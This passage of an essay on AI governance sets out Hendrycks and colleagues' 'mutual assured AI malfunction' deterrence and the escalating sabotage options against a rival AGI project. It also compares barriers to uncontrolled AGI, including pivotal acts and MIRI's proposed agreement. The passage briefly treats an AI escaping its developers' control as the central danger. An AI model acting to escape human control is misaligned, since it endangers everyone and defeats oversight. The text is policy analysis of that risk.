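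Hendrycks and colleagues are doubtful about any moratorium because militaries want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would expect the other to cheat. They mainly criticize voluntary pauses and treaties without verification, so their argument applies less to an agreement with inspectors and sanctions. But the political problem remains, because governments would first have to accept the inspectors.

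### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. If one state tries to build a superintelligence, it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

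The rivals could start by spying on the project and then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Defending against all this would be very hard. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

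If this works, Yudkowsky is wrong that only powerful AI can stop other projects, at least while those projects need enormous data centres, which missiles can already destroy. Deterrence also restrains incumbents, since a foreign government would not care whether a dangerous developer held an American licence. But it works best against projects large enough to find. A state that could threaten Colossus 2 might never learn about 240 rented chips. For terrorists and other small groups, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI systems.

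States would also have to agree on what deserves an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and permit inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial use. That distinction may be hard to draw. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and employees, could not say with confidence how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency might attack too early or notice the danger too late.

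*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that AI might make developers so good at detecting intruders and protecting their computers that secret sabotage and cyberattacks would stop working. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which would make any crisis far more dangerous. Even if deterrence worked, it would only delay superintelligence, and only for as long as every major power remained able and willing to attack.

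### Barriers built for profit and for safety

The proposals differ in whom they restrain, who supervises the incumbents, and how well they would work as costs fall. The table also includes a pivotal act for comparison.

| Approach | Who it restrains | Who checks the incumbents | What happens as costs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High costs and captured regulation | Newcomers | A regulator the incumbents influence | More groups can afford to build AGI, and fixed compute thresholds miss their models |
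| Pivotal process | Anyone running a rogue AI | The other institutions taking part | Institutions have more computers to monitor |
| Global regulation | Anyone who has not shown their AGI is safe | Governments | Governments have to watch smaller projects |
| MIRI's agreement | Everyone | The United States, China and other members | Research limits slow the fall itself |
| Threatened sabotage | States and companies with large projects | Rival states | Rivals struggle to find small projects |
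| Pivotal act | Everyone except the developer who performs it | Nobody, unless that developer permits it | The developer may have to keep intervening |

Part of the barrier created by cost and self-interest already exists, which is a clear advantage. Training runs are expensive even without an agreement between hostile governments. But the barrier doesn't stop the nearest rivals, and it weakens as costs fall. An incumbent has little reason to fix these gaps if doing so would restrict its own work.

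A barrier designed for safety would also cover the incumbents, and could include measures that no company would have a commercial reason to want, such as stopping its own research. That makes it much harder to establish than a barrier that only keeps out newcomers.

High costs could still help if they delayed newcomers long enough for one of the other barriers to be put in place. In the discussion with Ngo, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the time AGI arrives would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. High costs might keep small groups out for that year without any new law, but the incumbents would use the time to build more powerful systems unless somebody made them pause too.
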